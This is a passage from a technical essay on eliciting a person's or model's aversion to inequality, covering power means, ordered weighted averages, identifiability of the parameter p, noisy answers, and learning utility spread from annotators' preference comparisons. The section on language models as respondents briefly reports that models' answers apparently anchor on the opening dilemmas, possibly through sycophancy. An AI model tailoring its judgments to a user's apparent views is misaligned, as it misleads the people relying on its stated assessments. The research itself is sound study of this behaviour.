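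These bounds assume that the weights are known, that the respondent's judgments follow a power mean, and that no answer is a mistake.

### Eliciting the weights of an ordered weighted average

The ordered weighted average has a separate weight for each rank, so a researcher has more to estimate. *Active Preference Learning Based on Generalized Gini Functions* (Bourdache and Perny, 2019) studies the version in which the weights never increase from the worst-off person to the best-off. It fixes the worst-off person's weight at 1, so the others lie between 0 and 1.

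The questions isolate one weight at a time. With three people, comparing (0, 3, 3) with (1, 1, 3) tests the second weight. Choosing (0, 3, 3) takes 1 from the lowest rank and adds 2 to the middle one, so a respondent who chooses it must give the middle rank at least half the weight of the lowest. Comparing (0, 1, 3) with (1, 1, 1) does the same for the third weight. Each answer halves the range of possible values for one weight, and questions with different numbers can test any value.

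For an ordered weighted average over n people, at most n⌈log₂(1/δ)⌉ questions are needed to guarantee a decision whose welfare falls short of the highest attainable by no more than a fraction δ of the whole scale of possible welfare. With ten people and δ = 5 percent, the limit is 50 questions. For a power mean with ten equally weighted groups, the bounds of Becquey and colleagues give five questions for a comparable guarantee, a loss of at most 5 percent of the largest possible malfare. The ordered weighted average can express attitudes that no power mean can, such as caring only about the two lowest ranks, but it requires more questions as the group grows.

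In practice a researcher needs fewer questions, because a good decision can be reached while some of the weights are still vague. Bourdache and Perny measure the regret of an option, which is the most welfare that choosing it could forgo, given the weights still possible. In their faster strategy, the respondent compares the option with the lowest regret to its strongest rival. In one example, the choice is among seven items of limited total weight, each with a different utility for three people. The main candidates give the three people utilities of (70, 61, 37), (55, 49, 48) and (71, 50, 45). With simulated answers, two questions of this kind were enough to show that the last was best, although the weights remained imprecise. Halving the range of each weight took four questions.

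The gap was wider in simulations with ten people and 50 items. The regret-based strategy took about 5 questions to bring the regret below a tenth of its initial value, and halving took about 17, while 30 randomly selected questions were not enough. But the regret-based strategy has no useful upper limit on the number of questions, and weights left vague after one decision may matter in the next. Someone who wants to understand the respondent's attitude to inequality, or to apply it elsewhere, has more reason to ask the roughly 17 questions that halving needs.

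Unknown weights would also make the search for p longer. The simplest case is a weighted sum, where p is 1 and only the weights are unknown. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility*, give what they describe as the first quantitative guarantee for a search that uses each error-free answer to narrow the set of possible weights. By their formula, it takes at most 18 questions for three weights, and 459 for ten, to shrink the maximum error to a twentieth of its initial limit. These are worst-case figures for weights on product features, which can be negative, so weights on people or groups may need fewer questions. But they show that the search for p is short largely because p is the only unknown.

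### Learning from whole decisions

Officials and managers seldom compare just two options. More often they pick one plan out of many, which implicitly compares it with every plan they rejected. Baak, Goerigk and Hartisch (2022), in *A Preference Elicitation Approach for the Ordered Weighted Averaging Criterion*, infer the weights from such choices without asking any questions.

Their worked example has four possible plans, each with a cost in three scenarios. Sorted from highest to lowest, the costs are (21, 15, 14), (20, 16, 11), (19, 17, 13) and (18, 18, 13). The decision maker picks the first plan, even though it has the highest worst-case cost. If a higher cost never gets less weight than a lower one, the only weights that explain this choice are a half on the highest cost, a half on the second and zero on the third. These weights give all four plans a score of 18. Baak and colleagues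 built the example to have a unique answer, but a real choice usually leaves a region of possible weights. With several observed choices, their method looks for the weights closest to all the regions, so it still produces an estimate if the decision maker was inconsistent.

In simulations with five objectives and 16 observed choices, each selecting 20 of 40 items, one observed choice helped recover the weights slightly less than five pairwise comparisons did. It helped much less when the true weights were close to the worst-case rule, because many different weights then explain the same choices. In those cases the method often settled on the worst-case rule itself, which makes it harder to tell a strong concern for the worst-off from an absolute one.

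The pairwise comparisons in these simulations used randomly generated efficient plans and did not adapt to earlier answers. Random questions did badly in Bourdache and Perny's test, so an observed choice is probably worth fewer than five well-chosen comparisons. The advantage of observed choices is that the data may already exist.

### When an answer is wrong

A halving search is fast because it never returns to a value it has excluded, but this also means it can't recover from a wrong answer. If a respondent's true p is −0.4 but they carelessly pick (4, 1) over (2, 2), the search will then cover only values above 0. Even if every later answer reflects their true p, the estimate will end up just above 0, the closest it can get to −0.4.

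A narrow final range is not evidence that the respondent has a stable p. Each new question tests a value inside the remaining range, so either answer is compatible with some p, and the researcher will not notice a problem. The search will also reach a precise number if the respondent follows an ordered weighted average or answers by tossing a coin.

*Incremental Elicitation of Rank-Dependent Aggregation Functions based on Bayesian Linear Regression* (Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard, 2019) gives an example of how much one wrong answer can matter. There are 101 options, (0, 100), (1, 99) and so on to (100, 0), and the decision maker puts a weight of 0.6 on the lower number. The best option is (50, 50), with a score of 50. One correct answer is enough to find it, but one wrong answer leads to a recommendation of (0, 100) or (100, 0), the worst options, with a score of 40.

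They avoid this by keeping a probability distribution over the weights. An answer makes some weights less likely but rules none out, and the model allows for random error in every answer. After the same initial mistake and five further questions, the procedure recommended (47, 53), which scores 49.4. In simulations with five criteria and 100 options, recommendations stopped improving much after about a dozen questions, which is roughly the number needed by a search that rules weights out after each answer. With 26 percent of answers wrong, the probabilistic method recommended the best option in half the cases, and the search that rules weights out did so in 36 percent.

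The probabilistic method still assumes that the respondent follows the chosen family of functions. Adam and Destercke (2021), in *Possibilistic Preference Elicitation by Minimax Regret*, try to test that assumption. They attach a degree of confidence to each answer and measure how far the answers contradict each other under the assumed family. Simulated respondents who answered at random 30 percent of the time produced detectable contradictions as early as the third question. The method also detected the mismatch when the researcher fitted an ordinary weighted sum to respondents who put most of their weight on the lowest score. Detection took longer when respondents followed an ordered weighted average close to a plain average, but the wrong model does less damage in that case.

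A search for p could use both ideas, as long as the researcher also asks some questions about values that earlier answers seem to have settled. Since p is the only unknown, a few repeats would add little work.

### Language models as respondents

Becquey and colleagues tried their search on four language models: GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout. They described a situation such as disaster relief, gave the model pairs of outcomes with a level of harm for each group, and used its choices to generate the next pair. They ran the search 100 times from p = 1 and 100 times from p = infinity, changing the group weights between runs. They set the sampling temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers. With ε set to 0.0001, the search took 10 questions or fewer on average and never more than 25.

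The search was fast, but its result depended on where it started. In the disaster scenario, all four models came out as roughly utilitarian when the search began at p = 1, and tended to be more egalitarian when it began at infinity. The starting point determines the first dilemmas, and the models seem to have stuck to the position those dilemmas suggested. The experiment tested whether each model has a consistent malfare function, and this result is strong evidence against that, at least for questions asked in this way.

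Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 were more utilitarian in the disaster scenario than Llama 4, so Becquey and colleagues reject the hypothesis that different models have similar malfare functions. This comparison is more informative than any single value of p because the models were all tested with the same procedure. An equally plausible explanation for the difference, however, is that some models are easier to anchor than others.

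Becquey and colleagues suggest that the cause could be sycophancy, the tendency of language models to give answers that match the user's apparent views. They think the opening dilemmas could act as a hint about the user's view, and propose mixing in random dilemmas to weaken it. They report no test of either the explanation or the remedy. A model's answers could also depend on where the search began because the model favours whichever option comes first or handles the arithmetic badly. Random dilemmas would reduce anchoring on the opening dilemmas but would not correct a preference for the first option.

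All four models date from December 2024 to April 2025. Studies of newer models have measured social preferences in other ways and also find that the answers depend on how the question is asked. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) measured how models trade their own payoff against someone else's. Reversing the order of the options without changing the payoffs made Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4-Nano less generous on average and GPT-5.4 more generous. GPT-5.4 also switched between a self-interested and a prosocial orientation depending on whether the prompt asked it to choose for itself or to predict what others would choose.

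Wording can also shift answers, as a run of opening dilemmas can. In *Fair Like Us?* (2026), models approved fewer allocations when asked whether each was "fair" instead of "acceptable", although advanced reasoning models were less sensitive to this change. The *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) found that most language models allocate resources in a strongly utilitarian way, but that simple threats or temptations in the prompt can move them toward more equal outcomes.

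Some of these effects are easy to control. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) presents each pair of moral violations in both orders. The same precaution makes sense with people, whose judgements can also shift with order. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a model's concern for others and for equality while allowing for flawed choices. The most direct check on p is to search from each end of its range, as Becquey and colleagues did. Each search takes about 10 questions, so the second is little extra work. If the two results differ, the gap between them describes the respondent better than either number.

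## When the same choices fit different parameters

Even if a respondent has a stable attitude to inequality and answers every question carefully, their answers may not determine p. Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if enough data would determine it. Whether p is identifiable depends largely on how the researcher measured the utilities and which options the respondent compared.

### The scale of utility

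Doubling every utility never changes how a power mean ranks the options. Raising every utility to a power doesn't change the options or the respondent's choices, but it does change the p that explains those choices.

An official who is indifferent between (6, 3) and (4, 4) has a p of −1, if the groups have equal weight. If a second researcher measures the same outcomes on a scale that squares these values, the options become (36, 9) and (16, 16), which tie at p = −0.5. On a scale of square roots, they would tie at p = −2. In general, raising the utilities to the power a divides the inferred p by a, because (u^a)^(p/a) equals u^p. Pardeshi and colleagues use this fact in a proof to multiply all the values of p at which a pair ties by any positive factor.

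The respondent's mistakes do not reveal the right scale either. In the logistic noise model, where τ measures consistency, dividing both p and τ by a leaves the probability of every choice unchanged, so the two fits are equally good however many choices are recorded.

Logarithms are a more extreme case. In base-2 logarithms, (4, 1) and (2, 2) become (2, 0) and (1, 1), which tie at p = 1. So someone who maximises Nash welfare on the original scale is a utilitarian on the logarithmic one. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, treat this as a choice of unit, which they define by a change to the world that raises everyone's utility by the same amount, such as one more unit of some good. If the change is a fixed percentage increase in everything people have, utility becomes logarithmic. They show that Harsanyi's utilitarianism and Nash welfare both add up comparable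 utilities and differ only in the unit, and that choosing between units requires further economic or ethical argument.

Researchers can remedy this by setting the utility scale before they ask about welfare, using evidence other than the welfare judgements, and reporting the scale along with p. Others can then test a claim such as "p is −1 for utility measured in years of healthy life". Choices between gambles could supply the scale, but researchers may then mistake risk aversion for inequality aversion.

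### The zero point

Comparisons between responses determine Bradley-Terry rewards only up to an added constant, and the constant affects p. In the table, different constants are added to (4, 1) and (2, 2). The last column gives the value of a tiny gain to the worse-off group divided by the value of the same gain to the other group, for someone indifferent between the two options.

| Constant added | Options | Tie at p | Relative value of a gain to the worse-off, at the unequal option |
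|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | (3.5, 0.5) or (1.5, 1.5) | 0.27 | 4.2 |
| 0 | (4, 1) or (2, 2) | 0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | (5, 2) or (3, 3) | −0.51 | 4.0 |
| 2 | (6, 3) or (4, 4) | −1 | 4.0 |
| 10 | (14, 11) or (12, 12) | −4.9 | 4.1 |

One and the same judgement can therefore look mildly or extremely inequality-averse. Even the sign of p depends on the constant.

Xiong and Singh's convention gives every objective the same average reward, C, under a baseline policy. A response that is 2 points more helpful than the baseline's average and 1 point less harmless scores (4, 1) if C is 2 and (14, 11) if C is 12. A response that matches the baseline's average on both objectives scores (2, 2) if C is 2 and (12, 12) if C is 12. A designer who sets p to −1 would prefer the second response when C is 2 but the first when C is 12.

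The convention also assumes that the baseline does equally well on every objective. A baseline that is very helpful but often harmful still scores C on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The "worst-off" objective is then the one that has fallen furthest below the baseline, which may not be the one on which the model performs worst. Even with this convention, a point on one objective may not be worth as much as a point on another. In the Bradley-Terry model, a point measures how reliably annotators notice a difference, which is a poor guide to how much the difference matters.

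A response that falls more than C points below the baseline's average on some objective gets a negative reward, and most power means are undefined for negative numbers. When Xiong and Singh tested another method that combines rewards directly, they replaced negative rewards with zero. With p at 0.5 and helpfulness and harmlessness as the objectives, that method ended 0.56 to 1.53 from the target, compared with 0.02 to 0.23 for their own. They suspect that training stalled because a reward held at zero gives the model no signal about how to improve.

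Replacing negative rewards with zero would also distort the data used to learn p. Both (4, −1) and (4, −3) would become (4, 0), so a clear preference between them would look like a random choice. A larger C avoids negative rewards, but at any fixed p it also moves the ranking closer to that of a plain average.

Blackorby and Bossert describe power functions that can handle negative utilities. For a negative utility, these take the power of the absolute value, restore the minus sign and multiply by a factor β, which sets how much negative utilities count and is one more parameter to learn. With an exponent of 0.5, such a function favours concentrating harm on one person when utilities are below zero, which is odd for anyone concerned with the worst-off. For example, it prefers (−4, 0) to (−2, −2).

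Another remedy is to measure everyone's utility from an agreed reference point, such as their position before the policy. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025), a study of traffic control, does this with costs. Any constant specific to one person then cancels out, and if everyone's costs share a unit, the result is a welfare function of Atkinson's form, with a parameter that has a definite meaning. But the reference point can matter a great deal. Suppose two groups start at (1, 3) and a policy maker must choose between (5, 4) and (3, 5). The gains are (4, 1) and (2, 2), so the choice tests whether p is above 0. If utility is instead measured from a common zero and the groups have equal weight, (5, 4) wins at every p, so the choice gives no information about p.

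A researcher who cannot justify a choice of zero for utility can instead fit the Kolm-Pollak family, which ranks options by the sum of −e^(−γu) over everyone's utility u. Its parameter γ works like p. At 0 it gives the utilitarian ranking, and as it grows the ranking approaches the egalitarian one. Adding a constant to every utility multiplies every term by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. The first pair in the example, (4, 1) and (2, 2), ties at a γ of about 0.48, and so does every other pair in the table. However, doubling every utility halves the γ that fits the same choices, so the researcher has to fix the unit of utility instead of the zero.

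### Weights

Suppose an official prefers utilities of (2, 2) for groups A and B to (4, 1). If the groups have equal weights, the official's p must be below 0. But a utilitarian who gave group B three quarters of the weight would make the same choice, because (4, 1) would score 1.75 and (2, 2) would score 2. We can't tell from this choice whether the official favours group B because it is worse off or would give it extra weight anyway.

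Swapping the groups' outcomes distinguishes these explanations. The utilitarian who favours group B now chooses (1, 4), which scores 3.25, over (2, 2), while the inequality-averse official chooses (2, 2) again. Choosing (2, 2) both times shows that p is below 0 whatever the weights are. If p were 0 or more, rejecting (4, 1) would require group B to have more than half the weight and rejecting (1, 4) would require group A to have more than half, which can't both be true. By similar reasoning, choosing the unequal option both times shows that p is above 0.

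By asking more questions, the researcher can find the equal level that the official considers just as good as each unequal option. The table shows these levels when group B has three quarters of the weight.

| p | Level as good as (4, 1) | Level as good as (1, 4) | What stays the same at any weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 3.25 | The levels add up to 5 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 2.83 | The levels multiply to 4 |
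| −1 | 1.23 | 2.29 | Their reciprocals add up to 1.25 |

The two levels determine p even if the weights are unknown, and the gap between them then gives the weights. Both answers must come from the same person, which cannot be guaranteed when the annotators in the records are anonymous. Records of past policy may also contain few swapped pairs if the same group is worse off under most of the available options.

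Weights can also hide an error in the unit used to measure one group's utility. If the researcher's numbers for group B should all be twice as large, (6, 3) and (4, 4) are really (6, 6) and (4, 8). With equal weights, choosing the first option seemed to show that p was above −1, but it actually shows that p is below 1. If the weights are also unknown, the fitted weights can compensate fully for the error, because multiplying a group's utilities by c has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying its weight by c^p. A sufficiently varied set of choices can then still determine p, but group B's estimated weight will reflect both how much the official cares about the group and how the researcher measured its utility.

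### Strongly negative values

Lowering p has less effect the lower p already is. The equal level that is as good as (4, 1) is 1.6 at p = −1, 1.15 at p = −5 and 1.07 at p = −10, and it never falls below 1. Only a comparison of (4, 1) with an equal level between 1 and 1.07 can distinguish p = −10 from caring about the worst-off alone.

When p is very negative, we learn little from even a well-placed question if the respondent makes mistakes. In the logistic model with τ at 10, someone choosing between (4, 1) and 2.25 for everyone picks (4, 1) 74 percent of the time if p is 1 and 24 percent if p is 0. If the alternative is 1.035 for everyone, they pick (4, 1) 59 percent of the time at p = −10 and 41 percent under the worst-case rule. Distinguishing p = −10 from the worst-case rule therefore takes roughly ten times as many answers as distinguishing p = 1 from p = 0. The likelihood, the probability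 of the recorded answers at each p, is nearly flat when p is very negative. Pardeshi and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the scatter in their simulated estimates.

Reporting the equal level along with p makes the uncertainty easier to interpret. If p is between −14 and −7, (4, 1) is as good as everyone having somewhere between 1.05 and 1.10, a narrow range even though the range for p is wide. Becquey and colleagues measure distance in malfare for the same reason.

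### Noise and dominated pairs

A change in the noise level can also offset a change in p. Suppose a respondent sees (4, 1) and (2, 2) many times and picks (4, 1) in 70 percent of cases. This suggests that p is above 0, but a strong preference for (4, 1) with many mistakes fits the choices as well as a weak preference with few. Each row of the table fits the 70 percent exactly.

| p | τ | Picks (4, 1) over (2, 2) | Picks (9, 1) over (4, 4) | Picks (3, 3) over (2, 2) |
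|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 70% | 70% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 7.2 | 70% | 50% | 95% |
| 0.25 | 14.2 | 70% | 12% | 99.7% |

Asking about a pair that ties at a different p, such as (9, 1) and (4, 4), resolves the ambiguity. So does asking about (3, 3) and (2, 2). Their scores are 3 and 2 at every p and with any weights, so the error rate on that pair depends only on τ. This works only if the logistic model correctly describes how mistakes become rarer as the welfare gap grows. Someone who makes mistakes on hard questions but never on obvious ones would appear more consistent than they are.

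Without noise, the choice between (3, 3) and (2, 2) is useless for learning p, because an option that is better for everyone wins at every p by the monotonicity axiom that Cousins lists. Many other pairs are also uninformative when there are two equally weighted groups and p is at most 1, because an option with both the higher total and the higher minimum always wins, as (5, 3) does against (6, 1). A record of a thousand decisions may therefore contain only a few dozen that help to estimate p. Before fitting, a researcher can calculate the value of p, if any, at which each recorded pair ties and check which parts of the range the record covers.

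### Which comparisons between people give p a meaning

The problems with scale and zero are part of an older debate about whether anyone can compare one person's utility with another's. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons thought it impossible. In a passage that Narens and Luce (1983) quote, he wrote that, for all we know, one mind might be a thousand times as susceptible to feeling as another.

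In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can combine individuals' rankings into a social ranking and also meet a few mild conditions, including that no single person dictates the result. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that measuring the strength of each person's preferences does not help unless we can also compare welfare between people. Researchers later studied which rules each kind of comparison makes possible. The table follows Blackorby and Bossert's collection of results for continuous rules that treat people alike. All rows after the first two also assume that anyone who fares the same under two options has no influence on how those options are ranked.

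| What we can compare between people | Rules that remain | What happens to p |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | It has no meaning |
| Levels: who is better off | The utility at one rank, such as the lowest | It is minus infinity if that rank is the lowest |
| Levels and differences: who gains more | The sum | It is 1 |
| Levels and differences, in a fixed unit | Kolm-Pollak functions | γ replaces it |
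| Levels and differences, from a fixed zero | Power means | It is free, so choices can reveal it |

So p is a free parameter only when it makes sense to say that one person is twice as well off as another. Roberts (2006) notes in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that people understand "A is better off than B" more easily than "A is three times as well off as B". The second statement needs an independent norm to serve as the zero point. One candidate is the level of well-being above which adding a person to the population would be an improvement.

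Roberts also gives an example of how a rule is limited without such a norm. If the rule ranks (10, 10) and (8, 14) as equally good, it must rank (9, 12) and (6, 18) as just as good, because they halve and double the same departure from equality. A power mean that scores the first two equally has a p of about −1.5. It gives (9, 12) a score of 10.2 and (6, 18) a score of 8.5, so it ranks the smaller departure above (10, 10) and the larger one below it.

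This difference can serve as a test. If a respondent considers all four options equally good, an ordered weighted average with two thirds of the weight on the worse-off person fits their answers exactly, and no power mean does. If the respondent accepts (9, 12) and rejects (6, 18), some fixed zero may be affecting their judgement, though not necessarily the researcher's.

Money can supply the zero. Roberts describes a method that replaces each person's situation with the income that would make them equally well off in some benchmark situation. Caradonna and Raines warn that these figures may not be comparable between people, even with the same reference prices for everyone. In their example, adding up the figures reverses the ranking of two tax reforms that raise the same revenue. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026), an engineering paper on cuts to the output of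 small electricity producers, also finds full comparability hard to justify for households without detailed calibration of what energy is worth to each customer.

### What choices determine when p is unknown

An official who considers (4, 1) and (2, 2) equally good will still consider the two policies equally good however anyone measures utility. The rate at which the official would trade one group's gains for the other's also varies much less than p. In the table of added constants, p ranged from 0.27 to −4.9 while the rate stayed between 4.0 and 4.2. Changing the scale leaves the rate the same once it is converted back to the original units. At (6, 3) with a p of −1, the rate is 4. In squared units it is 8, but an extra unit on the original scale adds twice as much to the square of 6 as to the square of 3, so the rate in original units is still 4.

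Comparisons between respondents are also fairly reliable. If two officials give the groups equal weight, and one picks (4, 1) while the other picks (2, 2), the first has the higher p on every scale that treats the two groups alike. A researcher could therefore learn which official is more averse to inequality without being able to give a meaningful p for either. If the only uncertainty about the scale is an unknown power, the choices also determine the sign of each official's p and the ratio between the two.

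## What one or two answers per annotator reveal about inequality

To apply a chosen value of p to a language model's responses, a designer needs to know how each response's utility varies from person to person, which ordinary preference datasets may not show. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but Nash welfare is 2 for the first and 1.73 for the second, so a designer who knows only the averages can't tell which response is better by that measure.

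### Indifferent and divided populations

Developers usually collect comparisons without recording who made them. If each person compares the two responses once, half will pick the first and half the second. People who all get a utility of 2 from either response and pick at random would produce the same 50-50 split, although for them the two responses have equal Nash welfare. Asking more people measures the split more precisely but doesn't show which population produced it.

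Suppose instead that everyone compares the pair twice, and the researcher knows which two answers came from the same person.

| A person's two answers | Indifferent population | Divided population |
|---|---|---|
| First response both times | 25% | 50% |
| Second response both times | 25% | 50% |
| One of each | 50% | 0% |

Each question still splits both populations 50-50, but a person's two answers are correlated only in the divided population. Mistakes make this difference smaller. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people pick their favourite 73 percent of the time when the gap is 1 point, so 61 percent of the divided population would give the same answer twice.

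*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows how to measure lasting disagreement from such pairs. The measure is twice the gap between how often two different people disagree and how often one person gives two different answers. In the Bradley-Terry example, those rates are 50 and 39 percent, so the measure is about 0.21. It would be 0 if everyone were indifferent and 1 if people were evenly split and never made mistakes.

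Some people may have no preference and answer only because the form requires it. Repeating a question can't distinguish them from people whose judgement wavers, but letting them abstain can. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a researcher needs both repeats and abstentions to tell all these cases apart. For one question, their 95 percent guarantee requires about 9,100 repeated pairs, 36,300 single answers and 570 answers with an abstain option, provided both quantities are at least 0.13 from the cut-off between low and high. In their simulations, 512 single answers, with at most 64 repeated pairs and 64 answers with an abstain option, were enough to classify cases reliably.

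Repeating a question has two weaknesses. Annotators may remember their first answer, which makes them look more consistent than they are. Repeats also show that people differ but give little information about how much utility is at stake. If the second response gave people utilities of 2.1 and 1.9 instead of 3 and 1, careful annotators would give the same answers, although the inequality would be trivial.

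### What ordinary reward learning does

Standard reward learning measures neither the disagreement nor the stakes. In the ideal case it produces the Borda ranking, which depends only on each response's average win rate against the alternatives. Halpern and colleagues prove this by showing that, at the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate must equal its observed one, since otherwise changing its score would improve the fit. The predicted rate rises with the score, so the response with the higher observed win rate gets the higher score.

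This ranking does not consistently favour or penalise inequality. Suppose the example also has a third response that gives everyone the same utility, and people always pick whichever response is better for them.

| Utility of the third response | Win rate of (2, 2) | Win rate of (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 for everyone | 75% | 50% |
| 2.5 for everyone | 25% | 50% |

The equal response ranks higher in the first case and the unequal one in the second, even though neither response has changed. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones, but the second row is an exception.

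Reward learning also gives too little weight to strong preferences. *The Sign Estimator* describes a population in which 70 percent prefer one response by 1 point and the rest prefer the other by a much larger amount. If that amount is 10 points, the minority's response is better by 2.3 points on average, but the majority's response gets the higher reward because it wins 51 percent of comparisons. Raising the minority's preference to 1,000 points would barely change that percentage, because those annotators already pick their favourite nearly every time. Many developers discard more information by keeping only the majority's answer to each comparison, which makes a 51-49 split look unanimous.

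*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, also follows the Borda ranking. It also proves that learning even the average reward from anonymous comparisons requires further assumptions. *The Sign Estimator* assumes that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. Under that assumption, which fails in the 70-30 example, the majority always prefers the response with the higher average utility.

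### Learning the average from one answer each

Luise Ge, Daniel Halpern, Gregory Kehne and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik make different assumptions in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*. Each response's embedding is a list of d numbers, φ, and each annotator has a matching list, θ, of how much they value each feature. The annotator's utility is

u = θ · φ = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θ_dφ_d

The squares of the numbers in θ must sum to 1, so people can care about different features, but nobody can have stronger preferences overall than anyone else. This is a substantial assumption about how people compare, and it excludes populations like the one in the 70-30 example.

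Since utility is linear, a response's average utility depends only on the average θ. To estimate that average, the researcher asks each person one random question. A question is the difference q between two responses' embeddings, and a person picks the first response if θ · q is positive. If we average q over all the questions where one person would pick the first response, the parts of q unrelated to their preferences cancel out, leaving a vector that points in the direction of θ. Averaging over everyone's answers gives a vector proportional to the average θ, with a known constant of proportionality. The number of annotators needed grows in proportion to the embedding dimension d, and halving the error takes four times as many.

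### Why the spread needs a second answer

The same anonymous answers don't reveal the spread of utilities. Suppose responses differ in two features, formality and detail. In population F, half the people like formality, with θ = (1, 0), and half dislike it, with θ = (−1, 0). Population D is split in the same way over detail, with θ = (0, 1) or (0, −1). A formal response with φ = (1, 0) gives half of F a utility of 1 and the other half −1, while everyone in D gets 0. The average utility is 0 in both populations, and every possible question splits both 50-50, so the data are identical. However, an inequality-averse designer should avoid the formal response in F and has no reason to avoid it in D.

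Two answers from the same annotator distinguish F from D. In one question, a response is much more formal and slightly more detailed than its alternative, q = (2, 1). In the other, a response is much more formal and slightly less detailed, q = (2, −1). People in F always give the same answer to both, yes if they like formality and no if they dislike it. People in D always say yes to one and no to the other.

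Ge and colleagues prove that this works for any population in their model. They use pairs of random questions to recover the second moment, the averages of θ₁², θ₁θ₂ and so on. People at θ and −θ cancel out when single answers are averaged, but not when products of two answers from the same person are averaged, because flipping both signs leaves the product unchanged. The first and second moments together give the variance of any response's utility, which is 1 for the formal response in F and 0 in D.

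The third moment describes whether the spread is lopsided, and higher moments add further detail. With k answers per person, we can recover the first k moments, but two answers per person are enough to determine every moment, and so the whole distribution of preferences. One answer per person determines all the odd moments, and the even moments can be built from products of two odd functions of θ.

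However, asking each person only two questions can require a much larger sample. With two answers per person, the proven sample size for the second moment grows roughly in proportion to d. For the third moment, doubling d multiplies the proven sample size by about 4 if each person answers three questions, but by about 2,000 if each answers only two. These are upper limits, so a better method might need fewer people.

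### Graded comparisons

One answer per person is enough if it also reflects the strength of the preference. In the graded version, annotators say yes only if the first response is better by at least a threshold between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.5 and the question q = (1, 0), half the people in F say yes and nobody in D does. Ge and colleagues prove that one such answer per person determines the whole distribution for almost every threshold, and the first two moments for any threshold. They give no sample size, because the method fails at certain thresholds and could need enormous amounts of data near them.

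Some projects already use this kind of data. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) mentions HelpSteer2-Preference, which uses preference strength when fitting reward models. Graded answers avoid the need to link two answers, but the theorem requires everyone to use the same threshold for a label. If people in F reserved "much better" for gaps above 1, none of them would use it here, and they would look as indifferent to formality as people in D.

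### Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation

With two moments, a designer can maximise what Ge and colleagues call risk-adjusted welfare:

average utility − α × standard deviation

The parameter α ≥ 0 sets how much the spread lowers the score. A response that gives everyone 2 scores 2, and one that gives half the people 3 and half 1 scores 2 − α. With two equal groups and α at most 1, the score is an ordered weighted average with a weight of (1 + α)/2 on the worse-off group, so it needs no fixed zero point.

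Measuring welfare as the average utility minus α times the standard deviation has drawbacks. Suppose everyone has a utility of 1 and a tenth of the people then rise to 11. The average becomes 2 and the standard deviation 3. With α at 0.5, the score falls from 1 to 0.5 although some people gained and nobody lost, which violates the monotonicity axiom.

The standard deviation also treats a few very badly off people like a few very well-off ones.

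| Utilities | Average | Standard deviation | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of people at 1, the rest at 4.33 | 4 | 1 | 3.74 |
| 10% of people at 7, the rest at 3.67 | 4 | 1 | 3.91 |

Risk-adjusted welfare scores these two responses equally at every α, while Nash welfare ranks the second higher. Computing Nash welfare exactly requires the whole distribution, but Ge and colleagues show how to approximate it from a few moments if all utilities are positive and lie in a known range. If the highest possible utility is 4 times the lowest, two moments are enough to estimate it within about 4 percent. If the highest is 100 times the lowest, even an estimate from ten moments is only guaranteed to be within about 12 percent.

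Measuring the spread is also harder than measuring the average. When the spread is small, an error of 0.01 in the variance can mean an error of 0.1 in the standard deviation. According to the paper's bounds, halving the error in risk-adjusted welfare takes 16 times as many annotators, compared with 4 times for average welfare.

### Can researchers ask the necessary questions?

The theorems assume that, for any direction in the embedding space, a researcher can find two responses that differ in exactly that direction. Graded comparisons also require the difference to have a set length. Real responses tend to vary in several ways at once.

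Suppose that among the available responses, any increase in formality comes with an equal increase in detail, so every question has the form q = (1, 1). Compare population F with a third population, E, in which people either value both features equally or dislike both equally, with θ = (0.71, 0.71) or (−0.71, −0.71). In both populations, half the people say yes to every question and half say no. But a response with φ = (1, 1) gives people in F utilities of 1 and −1, and people in E utilities of 1.41 and −1.41. The variance in utility is twice as high in E, and the designer could not discover this by asking more of these questions. The missing directions therefore matter even when the designer will only choose between responses of the available kind.

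Ge and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave learning from a restricted set of questions as an open problem. Their assumption is fairly plausible when a researcher can freely vary a handful of features, such as the eight that describe recipients in the food-donation data, but much less so for text embeddings with thousands of dimensions, where a randomly chosen direction may not correspond to any pair of sensible responses.

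Noise is also a bigger problem in high dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions, a typical random question of length 1 involves a utility gap of about 0.03, and under the Bradley-Terry model people with that gap choose the option they prefer 51 percent of the time. Ge and colleagues prove that two noisy answers per person still determine the distribution, but their sample sizes assume error-free answers. Their signal-strength formula implies that estimating the average would take roughly 2,500 times as many annotators with this noise as without it. Questions whose options differ more would reduce that number.

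Comparisons of any kind also fail to reveal whether some people are better off than others regardless of the response. In the first example, the people who get 1 from the second response might be 5 points better off than the others whichever response is given. The first response would then leave the two groups at (2, 7) and the second at (3, 6). Nash welfare would now prefer the second response, reversing the earlier ranking, but every comparison would stay the same. The linear model rules this out by assuming that a response with an embedding of all zeros would leave everyone equally well off. If that assumption is false, the estimated spread describes how much people gain or lose from a response, but not how unequal they end up.

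### Choosing among three responses

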